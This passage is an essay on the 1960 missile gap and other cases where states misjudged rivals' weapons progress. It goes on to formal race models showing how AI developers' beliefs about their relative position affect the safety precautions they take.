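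The National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*, a CIA history of these briefings, says that Dulles stuck very closely to the National Intelligence Estimates. A February 1960 estimate warned that 1961 would be the Soviet Union's "most favorable opportunity" to gain a decided advantage by deploying ICBMs quickly. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who often accompanied Dulles to briefings, later called the agencies' findings "sufficiently scary" to help people who wanted a new administration.

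Reeves claims in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that CIA briefers told Kennedy during the campaign that there was no gap. That is hard to reconcile with the CIA's own forecast of 150 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, when the United States would have about forty. Kennedy did exaggerate, by presenting a forecast as settled and saying little about the American lead in bombers. But there is no good evidence that anyone told him before the election that the forecast was wrong.

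The case against Kennedy is stronger for early 1961. According to Reeves, Eisenhower told him on 19 January that there was no missile gap. In early February Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, told reporters at a background briefing that the gap was unlikely to appear. On 8 February Kennedy said at a press conference that it would be "premature" to say whether there was a gap. Reeves calls this a lie. The answer was defensible, because the agencies had not yet revised their figures, but it was also convenient, because McNamara was about to recommend spending another $2 billion on defence.

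### Why Moscow bluffed and built so little

Khrushchev's threatening boasts about missiles were largely defensive. Timothy Naftali, a historian of the Kennedy–Khrushchev years, told the JFK Library panel that Soviet records show no plan for a first strike. Soviet leaders feared an American first strike and thought the United States would take advantage of their weakness if it found out.

Soviet leaders could have tried to make their boasts true by building more of their first, unwieldy ICBM. But each missile took up to twenty hours to prepare on an exposed launcher, so American bombers might destroy it before launch, and building hundreds would have been expensive. Soviet medium-range missiles already threatened Western Europe.

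The Soviet Union was also short of money. Naftali said that Khrushchev decided in late 1959, after visiting the United States, to cut conventional forces and spend more on consumers, while investing in better strategic missiles that would take years to develop. Soviet leaders were discussing apartment buildings with collapsing balconies. Naftali said they were "making a decision to be behind" while Americans worried about a Soviet lead.

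Khrushchev may even have known how well the bluff was working. Prados pointed out that Soviet intelligence had recruited William Whalen, an American army officer with access to the National Intelligence Estimates. But the bluff worked against Khrushchev's own plan, because the Soviet Union was behind and needed several years to catch up, and he was giving the Americans reasons to build faster when he should have wanted them to relax.

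### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, ended the bluff in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. In the long excerpts that Time printed, Gilpatric gave no number for Soviet missiles. He listed American forces instead, including 600 heavy bombers, and said that the United States had tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. He also said that the American forces left after a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as destructive as everything the Soviet Union could launch in that attack.

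Soviet leaders already knew about their own weakness, but they learned from this that Washington knew about it too. Kahan and Long (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, add that the Soviet government now had to assume the Americans could locate its missiles as well as count them, which made a small force on exposed launchers look much more vulnerable.

Gilpatric later said that the speech was aimed partly at the dispute over Berlin, where the Soviet Union was challenging Western rights, and he also connected it with talks among the NATO allies (American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986)). The administration worried that Khrushchev would take greater risks if he thought Americans still believed in the gap. Some of the effects later attributed to the speech do not fit the dates. Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a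 German peace treaty four days before the speech. The Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested nine days after the speech, but Khrushchev had already announced that test.

The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, responded by accusing the United States of preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Early in 1962 Kennedy said that in some circumstances the United States must be ready to use nuclear weapons first, and in June McNamara described a strategy of striking military targets rather than cities. McNamara had privately rejected the goal of a full first-strike force, partly because seeking one would intensify the arms race. But Soviet leaders could easily see a plan to hit military targets as a plan to hit their missiles before they were launched.

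Kahan and Long argue that this weakness was the main reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. He wanted a quick way to put more weapons within range of the United States without an enormous ICBM programme. The Soviet Union already had reliable medium-range missiles, which could reach American territory from Cuba. American officials estimated that the deployment would double the number of warheads that Soviet ballistic missiles could deliver against the United States. Naftali reaches a similar conclusion from Soviet records released decades later. He says Khrushchev told the Soviet leadership that the Americans were now negotiating from strength, as the Soviets had done, and that Khrushchev then put pressure on the United States around the world.

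Khrushchev had other motives for putting missiles in Cuba. He said he was protecting the island, which American-backed exiles had invaded at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and during the crisis he offered to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade. He also tried to trade them for the American missiles in Turkey. Kahan and Long also mention Berlin and his position at home. These explanations are compatible with a wish to repair the nuclear balance, but they make it hard to say how much the balance contributed to his decision.

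It is harder still to say how much the speech contributed. The Soviet Union would have been behind, and falling further behind, even if Gilpatric had said nothing. But in October 1961 it lost the chance to wait for better missiles while Americans overestimated the ones it had. Naftali finds it odd that nobody in the administration suggested telling Khrushchev privately, since the Kennedy brothers had a secret channel to him. He doesn't claim that this would have worked, and there is some reason to doubt it, because Khrushchev had turned down offers on space and nuclear testing through that channel earlier in 1961.

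### Why the build-up outlasted the gap

The dates of the main American decisions show how little the missile programme depended on the latest estimate.

| Date | American decision | Official estimate at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 1955 | Order for 120 missiles by January 1960 | No missile-gap estimate yet |
| January 1961 | Goals of 540 Minutemen by mid-1964 and 19 Polaris submarines | 150 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 (CIA director's figure) |
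| February 1961 | Five Polaris submarines brought forward by ten months; proposal to double the capacity to produce Minutemen | The same, though McNamara already doubted the gap |
| 29 August 1961 | McNamara's draft plan for long-range forces goes to the services | 50–100 |
| Autumn 1961 | McNamara recommends 1,000 Minutemen and 656 Polaris missiles by mid-1967 | 10–25 |

The early speed-up fits the belief that the United States was in danger. Kahan and Long say that Kennedy's officials took office genuinely worried. McNamara put Polaris ahead of Minuteman because submarines were hard to attack, a choice consistent with fear of a Soviet first strike. But he and Gilpatric changed their minds quickly. Gilpatric told WGBH that by February or March 1961 they had concluded that the gap was "in our favor".

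Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, argues that the Kennedy administration kept the myth of the gap alive to justify its military build-up. Within months of taking office, Kennedy won two extra appropriations that raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent. Preble's argument is strongest for these months, when McNamara doubted that the gap existed but the White House would not confirm his doubts. It is weaker after October, when Gilpatric spoke publicly of American nuclear superiority at Hot Springs, because an administration that wanted to preserve the myth is unlikely to have sent him. The argument also has to account for the money spent on conventional forces, which Kennedy wanted to strengthen for other reasons.

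The decisions of autumn 1961 are the main difficulty for the idea that behaviour follows the perceived lead. Kennedy's plan called for 1,656 Minuteman and Polaris missiles, almost twice the 844 in Eisenhower's. The comparison is a little unfair to Kennedy, because his plan ran three years longer and Eisenhower's would probably have grown too. McNamara's draft also predates the estimate of 21 September. Still, the new estimate was a good reason to reconsider. The Bureau of the Budget and Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, argued for cuts to the missile programme, but according to the Office of the Historian they failed.

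Bargaining with the armed services explains some of this. The journalist Fred Kaplan told the JFK Library panel that the White House wanted 600 Minutemen, the Joint Chiefs of Staff 2,000 and the Strategic Air Command 10,000. When Kennedy asked why McNamara had settled on 1,000, McNamara said it was the lowest number he could get the Chiefs to accept. McNamara was cancelling other weapons at the time and could win only so many fights. The written record supports at least part of this account. In September 1961 General Curtis LeMay objected that McNamara's proposals for some strategic weapons were "substantially below" what the services had recommended (LeMay, in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*). The 1,000 Minutemen were more than Eisenhower had planned but fewer than the generals wanted.

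Some officials also wanted superiority whether or not there was a gap. A transition team under Paul Nitze, who then took a senior post under McNamara, recommended adding "some admixture of possible 'win' capabilities" to a secure deterrent. In July 1961 the National Security Council heard a briefing on plans for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. The American Prospect (1994), which published the record of the meeting, reports that some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected the United States to have enough missile superiority by late 1963 for a first strike that might succeed. For such officials, evidence that the Soviet force was small made a large American force more attractive.

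McNamara gave a different explanation in 1967, saying that the United States had kept to its plan as a "hedge" because the Soviet Union could produce many missiles and might decide to do so. This explanation has some merit, since missiles take years to build and the Soviet force did grow from four ICBMs to 91 by mid-1963. But the September estimate had already allowed for growth to between 75 and 125 by then. A hedge against that did not obviously require 1,000 Minutemen, and Kennedy asked McNamara why the country needed so many when the Soviet Union had fewer than expected. Naftali summarizes the answer as political, in that nobody wanted to be responsible if the Soviet Union started a large programme and pulled ahead four years later.

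Naftali sees a clearer effect of the new estimates on counterinsurgency policy. Once the Soviet missile force turned out to be small, he argues, Washington began to worry more about Soviet-backed subversion, and in January 1962 it set up a high-level group on counterinsurgency. The new estimates probably played a part, but months before they fell, at his first National Security Council meeting, Kennedy had asked for more emphasis on fighting guerrillas.

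Daniel Ellsberg's testimony is the best evidence that insiders really believed in the gap. He joined RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, in the late 1950s. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he describes working seventy-hour weeks and says he didn't join the retirement plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect. He and his colleagues thought they were in "a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that he later called his part in that race the greatest mistake of his life.

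Ellsberg's memory is not reliable on every point. He recalled that the 1961 estimate credited the Soviet Union with exactly four ICBMs, but the September estimate gave 10 to 25, and Prados says that the number four never appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate. That doesn't matter much for his main claim, which is about what he and his colleagues believed. As an analyst, he can explain why talented people worked so hard on nuclear strategy, but not the number of Minutemen, which depended on McNamara, the Chiefs and Congress.

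Ellsberg also reasoned from the correction that if the Soviet Union could have built hundreds of missiles and had chosen not to, it was probably not preparing to conquer the world. Much of the government did not draw that conclusion. Kaplan described CIA analysts struggling with it, because almost everyone in American intelligence had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to strike first. McNamara's hedge makes most sense if he accepted the new count but still expected the Soviet Union to race. Beliefs about how many missiles the Soviet Union had changed in September 1961, but the remaining beliefs about what it would do next still mattered.

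So politics was mostly responsible for the final number, while fear of a Soviet lead had more to do with the hurry before it. The programme's later history supports this. From February 1963 Kennedy asked more than once for a study of where the missile gap had come from. Naftali suspects that he wanted arguments for buying fewer Minutemen. He got a long memorandum that May, but the country still ended up with 1,000 Minutemen. A later budget paper, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, recommended keeping 1,000 into the 1970s and fitting 400 of them with several warheads each.

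## Other races in which a rival's progress was misjudged

People often cite the missile gap to warn against panicking about a rival, and they may have picked it because it makes that point so well. False alarms are easier to find than other errors. A country that wrongly thinks it is behind may start a crash programme, which leaves budgets, speeches and statements of regret for historians to study. A country that wrongly thinks it is ahead is later surprised, and correct judgements leave little to write about. A collection of famous mistakes will therefore probably exaggerate how often countries overestimate their rivals.

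### The German atomic bomb

German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and many physicists who had fled Europe feared Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. One of them, Leo Szilard, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American programme. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes the project that followed as a rush to beat Germany, which was not making a similar effort.

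Germany considered an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb but decided against it in June 1942. Albert Speer, who ran armaments production, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the labour and materials for other weapons. Roosevelt had approved the American programme only eight months earlier. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its spending peaked in 1944 at 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

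The physicists' fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939, since Germany had the scientists and had not yet decided whether to build one. Germany decided against it in 1942, but for about two years almost nobody on the Allied side knew. As with the Soviet ICBM in 1958, observers understood roughly what the rival could do but missed its decision not to do it.

Learning the truth about Germany's progress changed the American project very little. Late in 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, heard from a British associate that there was no German programme to deter. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason, which he kept secret under threat of deportation. In 1985 he recalled that he had also resigned because the war in Europe would clearly end before the bomb was ready. His colleagues could have worked that out without secret intelligence,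 but they stayed. In July 1945 Szilard and about seventy others did petition for the United States to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender.

Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That figure rests on a guess about what other governments would have done after the war, and it could easily be too high, because the basic physics was no longer secret by 1939. The money spent and the early arrival of the bomb are clearer downsides, though many people at the time would have counted the early arrival as a benefit.

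### Rivals who were further along than expected

American officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, underestimating how soon it would build an atomic bomb. Belfield cites an American estimate that it would need a decade. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with a great deal of help from spies in the American project.

The agencies then overestimated Soviet progress. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a CIA-published history, quotes a memorandum of August 1950 in which the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 bombs it could use against the United States. The Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. The surprise of 1949 can explain only part of the error, since the Korean War, which began in June 1950, had also raised fears.

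The best-documented underestimate is of Soviet ICBMs. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, compared past American forecasts with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and accused the intelligence agencies of systematically underestimating Soviet deployments. Garthoff's figures, taken from the National Intelligence Estimates, confirm this for the ICBM forecasts of the mid-1960s.

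| Estimate | Projected for | Soviet ICBM launchers projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

Every range in the table is too low, and in 1964 even the Air Force expected only 600 to 900 launchers by mid-1970. The agencies' figures for the current year and the next one or two were accurate, because satellites could photograph silos under construction. Beyond that, analysts had to guess how many silos Soviet leaders would want, and they assumed that a modest deterrent would be enough. In March 1963, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) reported no sign that the Soviet Union was trying even to match American numbers of intercontinental weapons.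 Garthoff finds this view hard to understand, since the United States also said it wanted a deterrent, yet had chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs.

According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, US intelligence agencies underestimated the number of Soviet launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had previously overestimated it, but the error was a far smaller share of the actual force. The highest figure in the 1964 range was about half the true number, whereas the lowest figure in the February 1960 range for mid-1961 was 35 times the true number.

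Any military harm from the misjudgment is hard to find. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967 because it was moving to missiles with several warheads each, and in 1980 it still had about 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. However, the analysts lost credibility, which mattered in the following decade.

During the missile gap itself, the agencies also underestimated the Soviet force of medium- and intermediate-range missiles. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 250 launchers for these missiles, but it eventually had 709. Their estimates that month included far too many missiles aimed at America and far too few aimed at Europe and Asia. Garthoff's explanation is that American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach the United States and assumed that Soviet planners had the same priorities.

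Soviet leaders overestimated the American biological weapons programme, which helped cause the United States to underestimate theirs. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up its biological weapons, and it destroyed them. Soviet leaders evidently did not believe the announcement. They thought the Americans were ahead and would cheat on the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Partly for that reason, Belfield writes, the Soviet Union broke the treaty and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

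### Team B

Wohlstetter's criticism helped bring about an outside review of intelligence on the Soviet Union. Members of a presidential advisory board on intelligence thought the estimates of 1974 and 1975 were too complacent about the Soviets, and asked for outside experts to examine the same secret data. William Colby, the director of the CIA, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. The main outside panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

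Its members had a real error to correct, since the agencies had just spent years underestimating the growth of the Soviet missile force. But they put nearly all their corrections on the side of greater danger:

- They expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had 235.
- They overestimated the accuracy of the two newest large Soviet ICBMs.
- They criticized the official analysts for expecting the SS-16, a mobile ICBM, to remain a small programme. The Soviet Union deployed none.
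- They described a military build-up that the civilian economy did not constrain. Soviet leaders had in fact just slowed the growth of military spending.

Team B also saw no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and treated that lack of evidence as a reason for more concern. This went further than the similar reasoning analysts had used about missing missile sites in 1960.

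Garthoff, a long-standing opponent of the panel's view of Soviet aims, concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms were wrong. Pipes continued to defend the exercise, saying that it had correctly shown Soviet nuclear strategy to be different from American strategy. He may have been right about how Soviet officers planned to fight a nuclear war, but the panel's forecasts about weapons were still wrong, as anyone can check.

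The panel's conclusions soon leaked and fed a fear that a "window of vulnerability" was opening in which a Soviet first strike could destroy America's ICBMs in their silos. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the window never existed, because the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missiles. Podvig notes that some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. In 1990 its entire strategic force, including submarines and bombers, had about 10,700 warheads.

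Team B gets too much of the blame for this second alarm, since the official analysts were already overestimating Soviet progress before it met. A 1989 CIA review, which Garthoff reprints, found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 substantially overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its intercontinental forces. In 1975 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would replace more than 90 per cent of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 per cent. On this measure, the estimates that critics called complacent were already too high. Analysts had missed the rapid missile build-up of the late 1960s, and the review attributes part of the overestimates to their using it as a guide to later years. The Soviet Union never approached that rate again.

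### Belfield, Ruhl and the cost of being wrong

Belfield used the German bomb and the missile gap to warn people who worry about AI. They might become convinced that a reckless opponent has a real chance, perhaps above 10 per cent, of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They might then support a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which Belfield put at about $84 billion a year. If the opponent was not racing, the sprint would mainly bring forward a dangerous technology before anyone had made it safe. Belfield advises them to make sure that a race exists before joining it, to be wary when officials insist on secrecy, and to remember that a sprint needs scientists, who can refuse to take part.

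Christian Ruhl, who was working on a report about military AI, replied that Belfield had left out the possibility that the scientists' worst fears were correct. Ruhl suspected hindsight bias, since we know that Germany gave up on building a bomb, but people in 1939 did not know that it would. Ruhl argued that when a rival's plans are very uncertain, scepticism is not obviously the right response, and a government should weigh the possible outcomes. One of those outcomes was a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons, so Ruhl thought the decision to build the bomb was right.

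A little algebra shows how much depends on the two costs. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is racing, *F* the cost of sprinting against a rival who isn't, and *M* the cost of holding back against a rival who is. If the other two outcomes cost nothing extra, sprinting is better on average when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If wrongly holding back is nine times as bad as wrongly sprinting, a sprint is justified when the chance that the rival is racing is above 10 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. Ruhl's argument works well for 1939 because the harm from wrongly holding back was enormous, while the harm from wrongly sprinting seemed to be mostly wasted money. Belfield fears that wrongly sprinting towards AGI could also do enormous harm, in which case a 10 per cent chance is a poor reason to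 sprint. The calculation also treats the chance that the rival is racing as fixed, although a sprint by one side may persuade the other to start.

Belfield accepted much of the objection. In the original post, Belfield had already called the scientists "arguably right", given what they knew, and in the reply said that the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 were defensible. But Belfield also argued that better information would have been very valuable in 1942 or 1957, and that neither build-up stopped when that information arrived, in 1944 and 1961. This seems the stronger part of the case, because it doesn't depend on blaming people for what they could not have known.

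Ruhl also asked when competition in AI would be "suboptimal", a term from the political scientist Charles Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004). Glaser asks whether an arms build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. If the state's situation requires a build-up, arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war. Arming is suboptimal when it fits the situation badly, leaving the state less secure and making war needlessly likely. A false belief about a rival can lead to suboptimal arming, but so can domestic politics, even when the state judges its rival correctly. The first months of the Manhattan Project look like a reasonable response to the danger as people then understood it. The 1,000 Minuteman missiles are harder to defend on those grounds, because Kennedy's government chose that number after learning how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

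### How often such errors occur

Another commenter pointed out that Belfield had mentioned underestimates only in passing and had not let them affect the conclusions. Belfield replied that the post was a cautionary tale and did not try to show which error is more common. Reasons to expect overestimates include fear and the money military organizations can gain from a threat, but Belfield considered the question open and wanted somebody to study it.

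Garthoff's history offers rough evidence that the missile gap is typical of the intelligence errors that become famous, but not of such errors in general. He lists nine lesser errors from the 1950s, four underestimates and five overestimates, none of which had an important influence on policy. The agencies underestimated Soviet military spending, medium bombers, uranium production and, early in the decade, military manpower. They overestimated submarines, aircraft carriers, all-weather fighters, the earliest stock of nuclear weapons and, late in the decade, manpower. The two errors that caused public alarm, over bombers and ICBMs, were both overestimates.

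The CIA's 1989 review comes closer to a base rate because it covers a whole class of forecasts. Since 1970 the agencies had predicted when 17 Soviet weapon systems would enter service. Their dates were too early for ten systems, about right for six and too late for one. If errors in either direction had been equally likely, the chance of at least ten of the eleven errors being too early would have been about 0.6 per cent. The true chance is higher, because the forecasts were not independent: the same agencies made them with much the same assumptions.

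Whether US agencies overestimated or underestimated Soviet forces depends on the weapon and the decade. A critic of Wohlstetter argued in The New York Review of Books that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out greater than the official worst case. Soviet ICBM numbers repeatedly exceeded that worst case in the later 1960s, which supports Wohlstetter. But his critics could point out that in those same years the agencies raised the possibility of up to 7,000 Soviet launchers for shooting down missiles, and by 1974 a treaty limited each side to 100.

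Nearly all of these figures come from one country's estimates of one rival, so they can't give the probability that a newly announced gap is false. They show that estimates can err in the same direction for years, and sometimes err in the opposite direction after analysts notice the mistake. An analyst who has just found that past estimates were too low has good reason to check whether the new ones are too high.

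## How a believed position changes the care a racer takes

People worry that a government or company that thinks a rival is ahead will cut corners on safety to catch up. Formal models of technology races show when a racer would gain from cutting corners, and how much that depends on what it believes about its position. In these models, better information does not always make a race safer, because two racers who learn that they are level may take more risks than two who are guessing where they stand.

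### A race that the faster team always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

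A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the **enmity** between the two teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of an enmity of 0.4, which makes a rival's win 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

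Armstrong and colleagues work out what the teams would do under three information conditions:

- **No information.** Teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, so they all choose the same level of safety.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability. A weak team concludes that it is probably behind and takes fewer precautions. With two teams, each sets its safety at its capability divided by 1 plus the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.
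- **Public information.** Everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, again up to 1.

The public rule follows from the incentives of the team in second place. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and the enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, the second team could win by taking no precautions, so the leader stops at 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If the enmity were 0.5, the second team would have something to lose from a disaster and be less willing to risk one. The leader could then raise its safety level to 0.6.

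The overall risk also depends on how much capability varies. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum, and a high maximum means that skill usually matters more than corner-cutting. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Information | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% |
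| Private | 33% | 78% |
| Public | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, a result Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". In 2013 they thought total ignorance was close to the real situation, since AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. AI companies now test their own models constantly, so it is more useful to compare private with public information, and which of these is safer depends on the case. Private information is dangerous when both teams are weak, because both then skimp on safety, while public information is dangerous when the second team is close behind. Once the maximum capability is fairly high, doubling it cuts the chance of two weak teams to a quarter but only halves the chance of a close race. Secrecy therefore looks better in the first column and worse in the second.

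### Giving the slower side a chance

In reality, the side doing better can still lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the earlier model but add luck. There are two states. Each has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s*, and its performance is

*k* = *x* − *s*

A state's chance of winning depends on the gap between its own performance and its rival's:

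chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × gap))

Here exp is the exponential function, and *m* is the **decisiveness** of the race, or how strongly a small performance advantage raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever anyone does. With a performance advantage of 0.25, a state wins 73 per cent of the time if *m* is 4 and more than 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck matters less and less, and the results approach those of the 2013 model.

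Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low when nobody knows which approach will work and high when the remaining steps are clear, and they use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily and worried less about safety. This fits their suggestion, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941. That must have raised enmity, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more.

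### When public knowledge makes a race safer

Public knowledge has two opposite effects in this model. It may show states that they are far apart, which lets the leader be careful, or that they are close, which gives both a reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless decisiveness is high.

Armstrong and colleagues plot a case in which the maximum capability is 1.44 and the enmity is 0.9. Without luck, their formulas give a 49 per cent risk of disaster whether information is private or public. Once luck is added, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6 and private information is safer above that, although the difference vanishes again as *m* becomes extremely large.

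The two effects are easier to see at particular leads. The table gives the risk of disaster for each lead, calculated from the model's equations, when the states know each other's capability and the enmity is 1.

| Known lead in capability | Risk if *m* = 4 | Risk if *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 59% |
| 1 | 15% | 14% |

When the states learn that they are level, the outcome gets worse in both columns, but far worse when decisiveness is high. When *m* is 4, a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning only slightly, so neither state cuts very much, but when *m* is 20, the same cut can decide the race.

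The risk in the bottom row is low because the leader takes full precautions and wins 78 per cent of the time. The weaker state still competes, and with *m* at 4 it chooses a safety level of only 0.32, less than the 0.50 it would choose in an even race. Under private information, a state with such a lead might not know that it had one, and so might not take the extra precautions that the lead allows.

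So the earlier warning about information holds only for some races. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager make this point in a plain-language summary, noting that leading AI companies published capabilities research and still invested in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict for close rivals. Their explanation is that the path to advanced AI was too uncertain for reckless haste to be worth the risk. That is plausible, but companies also publish to attract researchers and invest in safety partly to protect their reputations. They also warn against relying too much on any one model.

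It is also unclear which side of the line AI is on now. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about imminent human-level AI, citing a survey that gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at all job tasks by 2060. Many forecasters now expect this much sooner. By the reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues, confidence in rapid progress is a sign that states believe decisiveness is high, and if they do, the case for openness is weaker.

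The basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger, for instance by leading it to run risky tests. In the cases they examine, this makes the race more dangerous under all three information conditions, because each state bears fewer of the consequences of its own choice. AI seems closer to this version, since a developer in second place still trains and uses powerful models.

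### How much care a racer should take

None of this yet shows what happens when a racer is simply wrong about its position. For that, we need to know how a state chooses its safety level, given what it believes. Let *p* be the chance of winning that it believes it has, and *r* the safety level it expects its rival to choose. Its expected payoff is

*s* × *p* + (1 − enmity) × *r* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose the state considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *d*. There is a cost and a benefit:

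- If it wins, its technology is now less likely to work. It expects to win with probability *p*, so the cost is *p* × *d*.
- It is also more likely to win. With the logistic formula, the chance rises by *m* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − enmity) × *r*, so the benefit is the product of the two.

At the best choice of *s*, the cost and the benefit are equal. Dividing both by *p* × *d* and rearranging gives

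*s* = (1 − enmity) × *r* + 1 / (*m* × (1 − *p*))

If the answer is above 1, the state takes full precautions.

In the formula, a state that thinks it will probably win has a large *p*, which makes 1 − *p* small and the second term large. It chooses more safety because it has more to lose from a failure and less to gain from extra speed. A state that thinks it will probably lose chooses less safety, but even if *p* falls almost to zero, the second term doesn't fall below 1/*m*, because a victory with no precautions would be worthless.

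A state's belief about decisiveness matters in the same way. If a state thinks *m* is 8 when it is really 4, the second term is half as large for any given *p*. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might even cut corners because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. Two governments could therefore still frighten each other even if they agree on who is ahead.

Enmity affects the first term. When it is below 1, a state cares whether its rival's technology works, so a careful rival gives it a reason to be careful too. Bova and colleagues study lowering enmity through a "Windfall Clause", a contract in which each firm promises to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, which makes losing less painful. Suppose firms pledge half the prize to outside causes, and regard losing that money to them as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then behaves like one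 of 0.625. In the 2013 model, a leader ahead by 0.3 would raise its safety from 0.30 to 0.48. This doesn't require anyone to learn anything new about a rival, but firms must believe that the winner would keep its promise.

This formula leaves out the option to wait, which a racer that is behind may also have. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race over many periods in which states can hold off using a risky technology until they understand it better. In the model, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up, but a capable and very hostile state that is somewhat behind uses it anyway. If that is right, persuading a state that it is slightly behind may make it reckless, while exaggerating its rival's lead so much that it sees no hope may make it stop.

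Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Khrushchev bluffed in the hope that the United States would think itself too far behind to compete, and that it built missiles quickly instead. This fits the model less neatly than they suggest. They treat the missile race as one with private information and a capable leader far ahead, but the United States, which thought it was behind, was actually ahead. The United States also responded mostly by buying more missiles, and it isn't clear that this made each missile less safe. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrongly claimed that the Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and so took their time. They dropped the claim from the published version.

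### Two equal sides that misjudge each other

The missile gap is a poor example of private information for a more basic reason. In both models, a state that doesn't know its rival's capability still knows the possible values and how likely each one is, so its guesses can be wrong in a particular case but are right on average. American estimates of Soviet missiles, however, were too high year after year.

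The formula can show what such an error might do. If two states have equal capability, an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 4, the first term disappears, leaving *s* = 1 / (4 × (1 − *p*)).

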